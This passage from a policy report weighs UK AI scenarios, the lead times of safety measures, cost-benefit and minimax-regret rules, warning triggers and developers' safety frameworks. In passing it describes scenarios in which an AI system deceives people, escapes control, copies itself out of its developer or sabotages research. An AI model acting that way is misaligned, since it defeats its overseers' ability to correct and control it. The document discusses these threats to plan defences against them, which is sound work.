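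The proofs are much weaker evidence about other kinds of work. A computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. GO-Science lists the spread of skill from easily checked tasks to other tasks among the developments that could bring AGI before 2030, but a proof can't show whether this is happening. In November, METR found that none of the AI-designed tests were useful, which suggests that skill hasn't yet spread this way in at least one kind of research.

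People also chose the problems. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 of them before releasing hundreds of manuscripts on 6 October, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%. That is a remarkable achievement, but it doesn't show that AI can decide which questions are worth asking. The proofs also don't show whether AI can negotiate or remember what it learns on the job, which are other weaknesses AI has on the slowest trajectory.

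A better lower limit would be that by 2030 AI can produce original results wherever a computer can check the answer, though it may still be weak elsewhere. This matters for safety because it is also easy to check whether a hack has worked. Slow Burn is still useful for thinking about how slowly firms might adopt AI or how few jobs it might replace, but officials should not use it as the minimum for AI's abilities in mathematics, software or cyberattacks.

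### Leaving out probabilities and UK policy

GO-Science gives no probabilities, both because the uncertainty is deep and because scenarios help officials to imagine futures they would otherwise ignore. If one scenario were labelled 60% likely and another 5%, many departments would probably plan for the first and forget the second.

Assigning probabilities to scenarios this detailed would also be awkward. Six uncertainties scored from 1 to 5 have 15,625 possible combinations (5^6), and the report describes only five of them. The chance that any one of the five comes true exactly is tiny, and GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements from several.

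This objection doesn't apply to the three capability trajectories, which together cover most of the plausible range. Forecasters could estimate the chance of each trajectory without assigning probabilities to the stories. Planners need such estimates to compare costs with benefits. Suppose a safety measure costs £100 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage, but only if AI progress takes off. The measure is worth buying if the chance of a take-off is above 5% (100/2,000). An official who can't say whether that chance is 1% or 20% can't tell whether to buy it.

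Without probabilities to guide them, readers may also settle on the future they find most comfortable. In workshops in 2023, a research company showed the first set of scenarios to 32 members of the public. The participants preferred AI Disappoints, and one explained that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Some also found it realistic because earlier technologies had failed to live up to the hype. Events have since contradicted this scenario more clearly than any of the others. The workshops are only weak evidence about officials, since the group was small and people can like a future without expecting it. But an official who had settled on AI Disappoints would find nothing in the scenarios to show that it was becoming less likely.

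Both sets also leave out any new action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy to a scenario and see what changes. If a scenario already included a law requiring AI developers to have a licence, officials couldn't use it to judge what licensing would achieve. The omission also makes the scenarios a poor guide to how much harm to expect. GO-Science itself called it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030.

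The rule is hard to follow consistently. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, have agreed on international safety standards. Part of the scenario's high security score comes from this agreement, which the UK would have had to join. A department that used the scenario to test a proposal for international standards would be testing it in a world where much of that work was already done.

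### Three ways to use the scenarios

One of the three exercises GO-Science recommends is backcasting, in which officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the present, listing what has to happen at each stage and by when. In both the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, the decisive advance in AI comes in 2029, so if a new safety institution took as long to build as AISI did, the government would have to found it now.

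To stress-test a policy, officials take it through all five scenarios and look for where it fails. Suppose ministers wanted to rely on AISI to test powerful models before release. This could work in Slow Burn. It would be harder in Open Frontier, where many companies and countries are building frontier models and the UK has little influence over the Chinese developers that supply much of the world. It would also be harder in Take-Off, where the US government controls the best systems and gives its allies limited access several months later, and the leading system is good at deceiving people. Ministers would learn that the policy depends on American cooperation and that they need other safeguards.

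The third exercise is to consider shocks, in which a policy fails, a trend stops, or something unexpected happens. In one of GO-Science's examples, governments and companies agree on safety checks, but a general-purpose system turns out to have too many uses for anyone to test them all. AISI experienced a real shock of a similar kind in August 2026, when it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Any policy that relied on those tests would have needed an alternative for several weeks.

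The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own work. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question was how well the health and care system would use such AI. It therefore dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier and extended the other three scenarios further into the future to put the system under more strain. Officials examined the effects on patients, staff, social care and equity, then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to check whether the results were believable.

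By dropping the slower scenarios, the department in effect gave them a low probability, which the report deliberately did not do. Given the progress since June, that was a good judgement about capability. But the department also dropped Open Frontier, the only scenario in which open-weight models fuel frequent attacks on critical infrastructure, where hospitals are an obvious target. It could fix this by adding Open Frontier's open models and weak security to one of the scenarios it kept. GO-Science's published account of the project explains the method but doesn't mention any policy the department changed as a result.

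### The OECD's and Canada's scenarios

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes a similar range of futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Like the UK scenarios, it gives no probabilities, but it sets out arguments for and against each future and gives task lengths for the first three.

These numbers make the OECD's scenarios easier to check than GO-Science's. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 completes four-hour software tasks half the time. The OECD got this figure by doubling the length of task that AI could complete according to evidence available in October 2025. The paper came out in February 2026, the same month as METR's 12-hour result, so the four-hour figure was out of date almost immediately. If progress slows, the figure is two days, which the best systems have probably also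 passed if the OECD means working days.

The similarity between the OECD's range and the UK's is not strong evidence that either is right, because the two are not fully independent. GO-Science lists Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, among its expert advisers, and the UK's delegation commented on the OECD paper.

In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry took part. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a complete stall unlikely, whereas GO-Science does not say how likely any of its scenarios is.

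They also treat control as a separate question from capability. Their scenarios include both superintelligence that people can control and superintelligence that nobody can. If several countries each controlled a superintelligence, they might go to war. If only one country or company did, it might dominate everyone else. GO-Science mentions both an arms race and the concentration of power in Take-Off, but in that scenario, its only one with AI this advanced, the AI also escapes control. An official therefore can't use it to see which dangers would remain if developers could keep such AI under control.

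Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. They accept that people can reasonably doubt this timing, but argue that being unprepared would be imprudent, given the pace of progress, the money going into AI and the views of credible scientists. That is a good argument for starting to prepare, but a finance ministry can't use it to work out how much to spend.

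## Which safety measures to start before the forecast is settled

Ministers can make some spending decisions without knowing which forecast is right. But they first need to know how long each measure takes to build, because a measure that arrives after the danger is much less useful.

### Counting back from the date of need

The latest safe start for a measure is the date by which it must be ready, minus its lead time. Suppose a measure takes three years to build, and ministers want it in place before there is a 10% chance that a dangerous capability exists. If forecasters expect the chance to reach 10% by the end of 2028, the latest safe start was the end of 2025, a year ago. Work that begins now will finish in December 2029. To meet the 2028 deadline, ministers would need a version that takes only two years to build. Otherwise they would need a stopgap for 2029 or have to accept a higher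 risk.

The date by which a safety measure has to be ready should come from the early end of a forecast. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines could beat people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. If a measure takes three years to prepare, work on it should have started in 2024 to meet the 10% date, but a planner using the 50% date would not start until 2044.

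Ten per cent is too high a threshold for some measures. A defence that takes little money or effort is worth having against a terrible danger even if the chance is much lower.

### How long real measures take

Some of the best evidence on lead times concerns protecting model weights, the trained parameters of an AI system, from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of protection. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve level 5 and that some of the work might take years. SecurityWeek's report on the study gave a figure of five years.

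Secure buildings and chips are among the slowest safety measures to put in place. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with no outside connections, housed in specially constructed buildings. Its chips must protect the model weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or gets hold of the hardware. These chip features take years to develop, and an AI company has to request them before the chip's basic design is fixed. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that began work in March 2025 and aims to make security level 5 (SL5) possible by 2028 or 2029, which allows roughly three to five years.

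An emergency effort might be faster. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that a top-priority government programme could get from level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months. Most of the security professionals Dean polled expected it to take more than six months. But Dean thought companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were still at level 2 at the end of 2024, and an estimate made for a scenario is weaker evidence than a list of parts that take years to develop.

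For testing, the clearest example is AISI, which published its first overview 25 months after it was founded. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical safety research. It recommends spending up to $10 million over the first two years on areas such as independent tests of dangerous capabilities. It puts AI supply-chain security in a group that needs two to five years and more money. These are funding periods, not measured completion times, and only three or four specialists rated several of the top areas.

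Laws can take even longer. The UK government published its Online Harms White Paper in April 2019. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and companies' first major duties under it took effect in March 2025, almost six years after the white paper. Parliament can move much faster in an emergency, as it did when it passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020, but the government could not have trained a new inspectorate in that time.

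Some protections for critical infrastructure take much longer to put in place than others. A hospital may be able to install a security update in a day, while replacing a power station's control equipment can take years. Delay can also make the job bigger. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks, which leaves more systems to protect each year.

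The table counts back from the end of 2028.

| Measure | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5 security, as an emergency programme starting from level 3 | About 12 months | End of 2027 |
| A public testing body | 25 months | End of November 2026 |
| Research on AI supply-chain security | 2 to 5 years | Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026 |
| Level 5 security, without an emergency programme | Up to 5 years | End of 2023 |
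| A major regulatory law | Almost 6 years | Early 2023 |

Most of these dates have passed, but the measures may still be worth taking because the capability could easily arrive after 2028. It makes sense to begin with the parts that take longest, as RAND advised AI companies to do when they need to improve their security quickly.

### How likely a danger must be

Whether a measure is worth starting at all depends on its cost. Let p be the probability that the capability arrives in the period, D the damage it would then do, e the share of that damage the measure would prevent, and c the cost of the measure. On average the measure saves p × D × e, so it is worth taking if that is more than c. Rearranged, the rule is:

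p > c/(D × e)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI capability would cause £5 billion of damage and a £50 million safety measure would prevent 40% of it, or £2 billion. The measure is worth its cost if the capability's chance of arriving is above 2.5% (50/2,000). Two forecasters who put that chance at 10% and 60% should therefore both want the measure. If it cost £1 billion, the threshold would be 50%, and the decision would depend on which forecaster was right.

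| Cost of measure | Threshold | Average net gain if p is 10% | Average net gain if p is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | 2.5% | £150 million | £1,150 million |
| £1 billion | 50% | −£800 million | £200 million |

A better forecast can change the decision only if credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so officials should work out the threshold before they commission one.

D is the average damage if the capability arrives, not the worst case. If a capability has a one-in-five chance of causing a £25 billion disaster and otherwise does no harm, D is £5 billion. The cost should include any harm the measure does, such as delaying useful products. A late start reduces e, because the measure prevents nothing until it is ready. If lateness cut e from 40% to 10%, the threshold for the £50 million measure would rise from 2.5% to 10%, and the more sceptical forecaster would have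 no reason to prefer it to doing nothing.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). AI risk has no record of similar events, like the accident data car insurers use, and no precise model, like the one used to calculate poker odds. The probabilities are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are just as uncertain, and some policies could make a disaster more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can quantify the harm of restricting people's freedom for reasons those people can reasonably reject.

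The threshold rule works fairly well even when people disagree about the probability of danger. With a threshold of 2.5%, any estimate from 3% to 60% leads to the same decision. Uncertainty about the damage is a bigger problem. If the damage could be anywhere from £500 million to £50 billion, the threshold for the £50 million measure could be anywhere from 25% down to 0.25%. And if a measure might do more harm than good, a higher probability of danger is not a reason to adopt it. The rule works best for cheap measures that are unlikely to backfire.

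### Choosing without a probability

Planners who don't trust any of the probabilities can look for a plan that does tolerably well in every plausible future. Robust decision-making, developed largely at RAND, is a systematic way to do this. Analysts test a plan in many simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. The final plan may not be the best one in any single future. GO-Science's stress-testing is a simpler version that uses five scenarios.

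Minimax regret, a stricter rule, means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given future is its total cost minus the lowest total cost possible with any of the options in that future. Total cost is the price of the measure plus the damage it fails to prevent. The table uses the same £5 billion of damage and adds a bigger measure, which costs £1.5 billion and prevents 80% of the damage.

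| Option | Total cost if the capability arrives | Total cost if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £5,000 million | £0 | £2,500 million |
| £50 million measure | £3,050 million | £50 million | £550 million |
| £1.5 billion measure | £2,500 million | £1,500 million | £1,500 million |

The £50 million measure has the smallest maximum regret, which can be calculated without estimating a probability. The threshold rule also favours it over a wide range of probabilities. The big measure costs £1.45 billion more than the small one and prevents an extra £2 billion of damage, so it is the better choice only if p is above 72.5%. The forecaster who says 60% should therefore choose the small measure too. Officials can overspend if they compare an expensive measure only with inaction. On that comparison, the big measure would have looked worthwhile to the same forecaster,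 because it costs £1.5 billion and prevents £4 billion of damage, a threshold of 37.5%.

The weakness of minimax regret is that it ignores probability. Planners using it would still choose the £50 million measure if the capability had a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving, even though the measure would then prevent only £2 million of damage on average. If the possible damage were £50 billion, they would choose the £1.5 billion measure however remote the danger. Even a rough probability is therefore useful, at least for ruling out spending on such unlikely dangers.

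### What waiting is worth

Officials may be able to wait until they know more. If the capability has a 40% chance of arriving, buying the £1 billion measure that prevents £2 billion of damage would lose £200 million on average if they bought it now. But if officials will know in a year whether the capability is coming, they can wait and buy the measure only if they need it. Waiting is then worth £400 million on average, because it gives them a 40% chance of gaining £1 billion.

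This assumes that the measure works equally well a year later. If the delay halved the damage the measure prevents, to £1 billion, the measure would save only as much as it cost, and waiting would gain nothing.

Officials gain less by waiting when a measure is cheap. If the capability has a 10% chance of arriving, waiting for certainty saves £45 million on average, because there is a 90% chance that officials won't need to spend the £50 million. The delay would cost more than it saves if it cut the share of damage prevented from 40% to below 31%.

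In practice, a year's wait won't bring certainty, because benchmarks saturate and a single new assessment can move forecasts by a year or more.

Ministers can often pay for the slow part of a measure now and decide on the rest later. Suppose spending £100 million on design now would let them put off the other £900 million for a year without delaying the measure. If there is a 40% chance that the capability is coming, and they will know by the end of that year, they have a 40% chance of gaining £1.1 billion before subtracting the design cost. The average gain after subtracting it is £340 million. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends this approach for protecting model weights. The US government would develop the tools and build small prototypes now, then decide whether to build full-scale secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. Thiergart and colleagues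 also want companies to prepare early, so that they can switch to security level 5 within six months of deciding to.

The International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" in its 2025 edition. If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared, or it may be too late to prevent the harm. The report suggested that early warning systems could ease the dilemma, as could requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

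Measures that produce evidence are easier to justify before the forecast is settled. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. They also recommend funding research into how criminals actually use it, about which they say very little is known. A reporting requirement is useful even if the danger never appears, because a lack of incidents is also evidence. Waiting for conclusive evidence is also risky, because in the case of a rare disaster it may not arrive until the disaster happens.

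### Whether being unprepared costs more

Many people argue that governments should plan for fast progress because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. RAND's 2026 report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes both cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards and regulation could become chaotic. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing, skilled staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

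The case against starting early is that money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. Badly designed rules can also favour large companies over small ones, shut out open-source developers and stop people from using AI for defence. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. And anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can use the case for starting early to justify almost any spending, as happened with minimax regret when the possible damage rose to £50 billion.

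Both sides have a point, but about different measures. A testing institute costs little and remains useful if progress is slow, while a licensing system could do lasting damage if the danger it was meant for never came. RAND similarly distinguishes robust measures, which are worth having whenever advanced AI arrives, from timeline-contingent measures, which make sense only if it arrives within a certain period. Robust measures include technical expertise in government, testing and international forums. Strict near-term safety requirements are timeline-contingent because they assume fast progress. Waiting to see what happens to jobs is timeline-contingent because it assumes slow progress, so doing nothing can also depend on a forecast.

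For security, RAND advises governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. It also says security measures should respond mainly to capabilities that models have demonstrated. That is good advice for measures that take weeks to put in place, but those that take years have to start before a model demonstrates the capability.

RAND thinks governments can't wait for experts to agree, because the experts may disagree until events settle the question. It accepts that many of the preparations it recommends won't be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right, and suggests starting with quick measures. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, a new institution that takes 25 months to build will be too late for that milestone. Installing security updates and agreeing on access to companies' internal models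 could still help.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They don't expect experts to reach a consensus on the risks, and they don't think compromise will generally work, because a defence against one danger can make another worse. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market and leave many organisations exposed to a flaw in the same model.

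"AI as Normal Technology" recommends concentrating on resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. It calls many of the measures "no regret" policies because they would help whatever happens to AI. Examples are expertise in government, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI. But another of its recommendations, promoting competition and open-weight models, assumes that progress will be slow. The paper acknowledges that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so it advises pursuing this cautiously and being ready to change course.

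In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to dangerous capabilities gives defenders a few months at most, and that the urgent task is to use that time to protect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They accept that testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time. They suspect that governments have neglected resilience because it requires many public bodies to work together, whereas a president can impose some restrictions alone.

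*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the original essay, disputes the idea that governments shouldn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Lead times support this objection, because if a defence takes five years to build, governments have to decide now whether to build it against a danger five years away.

A few months before open-weight models catch up can also help prepared organisations a lot. A hospital with a working system for security updates could use the time, but one without such a system probably couldn't build it fast enough. Restrictions on access are therefore more useful if a country has already invested in resilience.

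Resilience gives less protection against an AI system that escapes control inside the company that made it, because the danger could arise before outsiders know the system exists. The company's own security matters more. Thiergart and colleagues point out that defences against foreign spies overlap substantially with those needed to stop a model from copying itself outside the company or sabotaging research.

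Narayanan and Kapoor now take faster progress more seriously. In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example because AI begins to improve itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will test whether this is happening. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, though in their first tests expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. They still want resilience to be central, but they now argue for it because institutions change slowly rather than because AI progresses slowly, so a planner who expects rapid progress can accept their argument too.

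The two camps had already agreed on some policies. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and several contributors to *AI 2027* wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and governments to build technical expertise. They also supported research on making AI follow human intentions, and agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.

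Some of the essay's forecasts look poor. The essay predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but within a year OpenAI's models were proving major open conjectures. But the policies don't depend on those forecasts. People who disagree by decades about when AI will match the best humans all support the policies, which is good evidence that the policies are robust. It would be harder for them to agree on details, such as exactly what a company must disclose.

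### Eight measures, sorted

The table sorts eight measures by whether they are worth taking under every plausible forecast.

| Measure | Type | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expand government testing of frontier AI | Robust | Officials need the results at any pace of progress |
| Require safety disclosures and incident reports, and protect whistleblowers | Robust | It produces evidence, and both camps support it |
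| Use AI to find and fix security flaws in hospitals and utilities | Robust | Attackers can already use AI to find them |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Robust | It works against attackers with or without AI |
| Design level 5 security and build prototypes | Robust | It keeps a slow option open at a fraction of the full cost |
| Build full-scale level 5 data centres | Contingent on fast progress | They would cost tens of billions of dollars |
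| License developers or ban open-weight models | Contingent on fast progress | It would reduce competition and access for defenders |
| Pay large-scale support to workers who lose their jobs to AI | Contingent on rapid job losses | The need depends on how firms use AI |

Securing hospitals and screening DNA orders are the safest choices, because criminals and terrorists are dangerous even if AI stops improving. The case for designing level 5 security is weaker, because much of the work will be wasted if no AI model ever becomes valuable enough for a state to make stealing it a top priority. The UK also depends on American companies to adopt the design, since they hold the weights of most of the leading closed models. The UK could contribute to the research and help test prototypes without paying for a full-scale centre.

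Open-weight models are the hardest case because nobody can recall one after its release. Testing a model for a few months first keeps open the option of withholding it, so there is a good argument for doing so even under slow forecasts. But a British ban would do little about models that anyone can download from abroad. If it prevented only 2% of the £5 billion of damage in the earlier example, a ban costing £50 million would be worth imposing only if the capability had more than a 50% chance of arriving. An agreement that included the United States and China could prevent far more damage and would therefore be worthwhile at a much lower probability, although it would probably take longer to negotiate.

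Payments to support workers can wait until jobs disappear, but work on the law and administrative system behind them can't, because RAND expects such schemes to take years to set up. Ministers could also agree in advance what level of job losses would start the payments.

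## Warning signs and rules that act on new evidence

If ministers decide not to start a measure now, they need to agree in advance on a trigger, which is an observation that will start either a review or the measure itself. Otherwise they will have to argue after every new test result about whether it is serious enough to act on.

### Building a trigger

A trigger has four parts. The indicator is the quantity officials watch, such as the length of cyber tasks that AI completes half the time. The threshold is the level at which the safety measure has to be working. The margin is how far below the threshold officials set the trigger level, to allow for progress between tests and while they put the measure in place. The agreed response sets out who does what when the indicator reaches the trigger level.

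Suppose the indicator doubles every d months, officials test every τ months, and the response takes L months. In the worst case, AI passes the trigger level just after a test, so officials should set it at

trigger level = threshold / 2^((τ + L)/d)

With a four-month doubling time, a yearly review lets the indicator grow eightfold (2^(12/4)) before anyone looks again. If the danger begins at 80-hour cyber tasks and the response is immediate, the trigger level has to be 10 hours. The table shows the margin, which is the number to divide the threshold by, for the same doubling time:

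| Time between tests | Immediate response | Response takes 3 months | Response takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 13 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 4.8 | 23 |
| 12 months | 8 | 13 | 64 |

If a measure takes 25 months, as AISI's first public overview did, the response time alone requires a 76-fold margin. With a threshold of 80 hours, the trigger level would be about one hour, which models passed in 2025. Such a measure should start now, so triggers are mainly useful for measures that take weeks or months.

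The doubling time is uncertain, and AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell from eight months to under five within a few months. The margin should therefore assume a doubling time at the short end of the estimates. It should also allow for measurement error. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12 hours. If the trigger level were 10 hours, the response would start only if officials used the upper end of that interval rather than the central estimate. They should use the upper end if the harm would be irreversible.

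Wide margins cause false alarms. If AI reached an eighth of the threshold and growth then slowed to one doubling a year, the danger would still be three years away. So the first response should be cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra tests or design work for a larger measure.

The formula assumes steady growth, which pass-or-fail tests don't show. AISI's Zero Energy range went straight from unbeaten to beaten in every completed run, so its results gave no warning. An easier test, The Last Ones, did give warning. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026, about five months before GPT-6 Astra could probably beat Zero Energy.

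Slow reporting can also use up the warning time. AISI announced the Zero Energy result 64 days after GPT-6 Astra probably became able to achieve it. If open-weight models catch up in four months and hospitals need two months to install overdue security updates, that delay leaves hospitals no time to spare. Officials may have known about the result before it was announced, however.

### What RAND would watch

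RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes five groups of indicators:

| Subject | What to monitor | RAND's view in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novel reasoning | Tests on which memorised answers don't help | Well below experts on the most novel tests |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks AI does, and its part in finding new directions | Large reported productivity gains, but people direct the research |
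| Economic value | Productivity, and use beyond pilot projects | Gains for some workers, none visible in national statistics |
| Investment in compute | Cost of training runs, and whether capability still rises with it | $100 million to $1 billion for a frontier training run |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests relevant to national security | Broad knowledge, but limited ability to carry out complex operations alone |

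The last assessment was out of date before the end of the year because AISI had reported the Zero Energy results. RAND thinks yearly assessments would be too infrequent if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

Its two examples of triggers are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revise any plan that assumes slow progress.

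Both examples need more detail before officials could use them. Officials could disagree about whether the first has happened, because AI can already complete some very large software projects whose results are easy to check. In the second, "half of AI research" could mean half the tasks, half the working hours or half the code. Officials also couldn't use OpenAI's October success rates to judge whether the second has happened, because those rates cover only tasks that staff chose to give to agents. A clearer trigger would name the tests, the organisation that runs them and the success rate, for example "an AI system passes half of METR's 80-hour tasks".

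RAND also matches the type of evidence to the type of policy. It bases security measures on tested capabilities because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Officials therefore need access to models before release. They must also judge whether a capability matters in practice, for instance whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

Policies on jobs can respond to observed effects, such as changes in employment and wages, because these effects usually take years to develop. RAND accepts that this approach would work badly if AI automated many kinds of office work at once, since retraining doesn't help people when there are no new jobs to train for.

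### Forecasts and tests in current rules

Most current rules respond to tests, incidents or the size of a developer. The main exception is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories divide the most serious risks into tiers according to what models can do. They must estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have already reached, and explain their assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for companies to adapt, includes a section for these estimates.

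Under the code, a company that can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable must deal with it before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards or restricting the model's release. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for capability gains after a test, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and people getting round the safeguards, but companies decide how large the margin should be. They generally have to update the safety report on their most capable released models at least every six months and review their whole framework every year. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold between reports and eightfold between reviews.

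Not every developer has signed. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories early in 2026, without Meta. Developers may also prefer to forecast late dates, since an early one could oblige them to spend money on safeguards. The EU's AI Office, which receives the frameworks, could discourage this by scoring the estimates for accuracy once the outcomes are known. For some estimates, that should happen within a year or two, much sooner than for most forecasts of AGI.

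Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI:

| Law | In force from | Main duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

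The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the date for the Illinois audit comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these main duties involves a forecast.

California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework*. A fixed limit becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, after two years a developer needs only about a twelfth of the compute to match a model that was just over the limit. The law will still cover the largest companies because they keep using more compute, but smaller developers could build equally dangerous models below the limit.

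The companies' own frameworks rely mainly on tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had reached version 3.0 by September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The framework defines critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one of those levels. The gap between the alert and the critical level is the kind of margin the formula calculates.

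OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical levels for dangerous capabilities. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though each new model could be High risk. This also leaves a safety margin, because safeguards can be ready before the tests are finished. But the plan covered only the High level, and within nine months a model had reached Critical.

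Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes regular risk reports and a procedure for outside experts to review them. According to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, Anthropic introduced the reports in version 3.0 and planned one every three to six months. With a four-month doubling time, capability would grow 1.7- to 2.8-fold between reports. Anthropic acknowledged that it is increasingly hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, particularly in biology, so a trigger based on a single biological test would be unreliable.

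### Whether to commit in advance

RAND recommends that governments use its indicators to structure regular assessments, and warns against treating them as tripwires that commit governments to particular responses. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people disagree about their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

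However, nobody had agreed what to do when a model passed a professional exam, so RAND's examples show only that thresholds with no response attached change little. OpenAI's cyber threshold required the company to introduce stronger safeguards once a model reached the Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to do so. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

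But a company can rewrite its own commitments. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had specified the protections it would need at each capability level. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that version 3.0 broke promises on which people had based important decisions, and that its fundamental principle is flexibility. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more favourable, arguing that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow.

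Both arguments support binding rules, because a company is more likely to keep a burdensome commitment if its competitors have to do the same. OpenAI now argues for such rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States based on what models can do. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing.

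*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or the evidence a company would need to pass. One suggested indicator is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that is closely related to pretraining loss. It could help decide when a model needs more scrutiny, but it can't show whether the model is dangerous.

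RAND's objection applies mainly to expensive responses. Lawmakers don't need to foresee every circumstance to write a law that automatically requires a review within a month, extra tests, and a public explanation if ministers then decide to do nothing. The law could leave the decision on a licensing system or a ban to ministers.

### What the UK has and lacks

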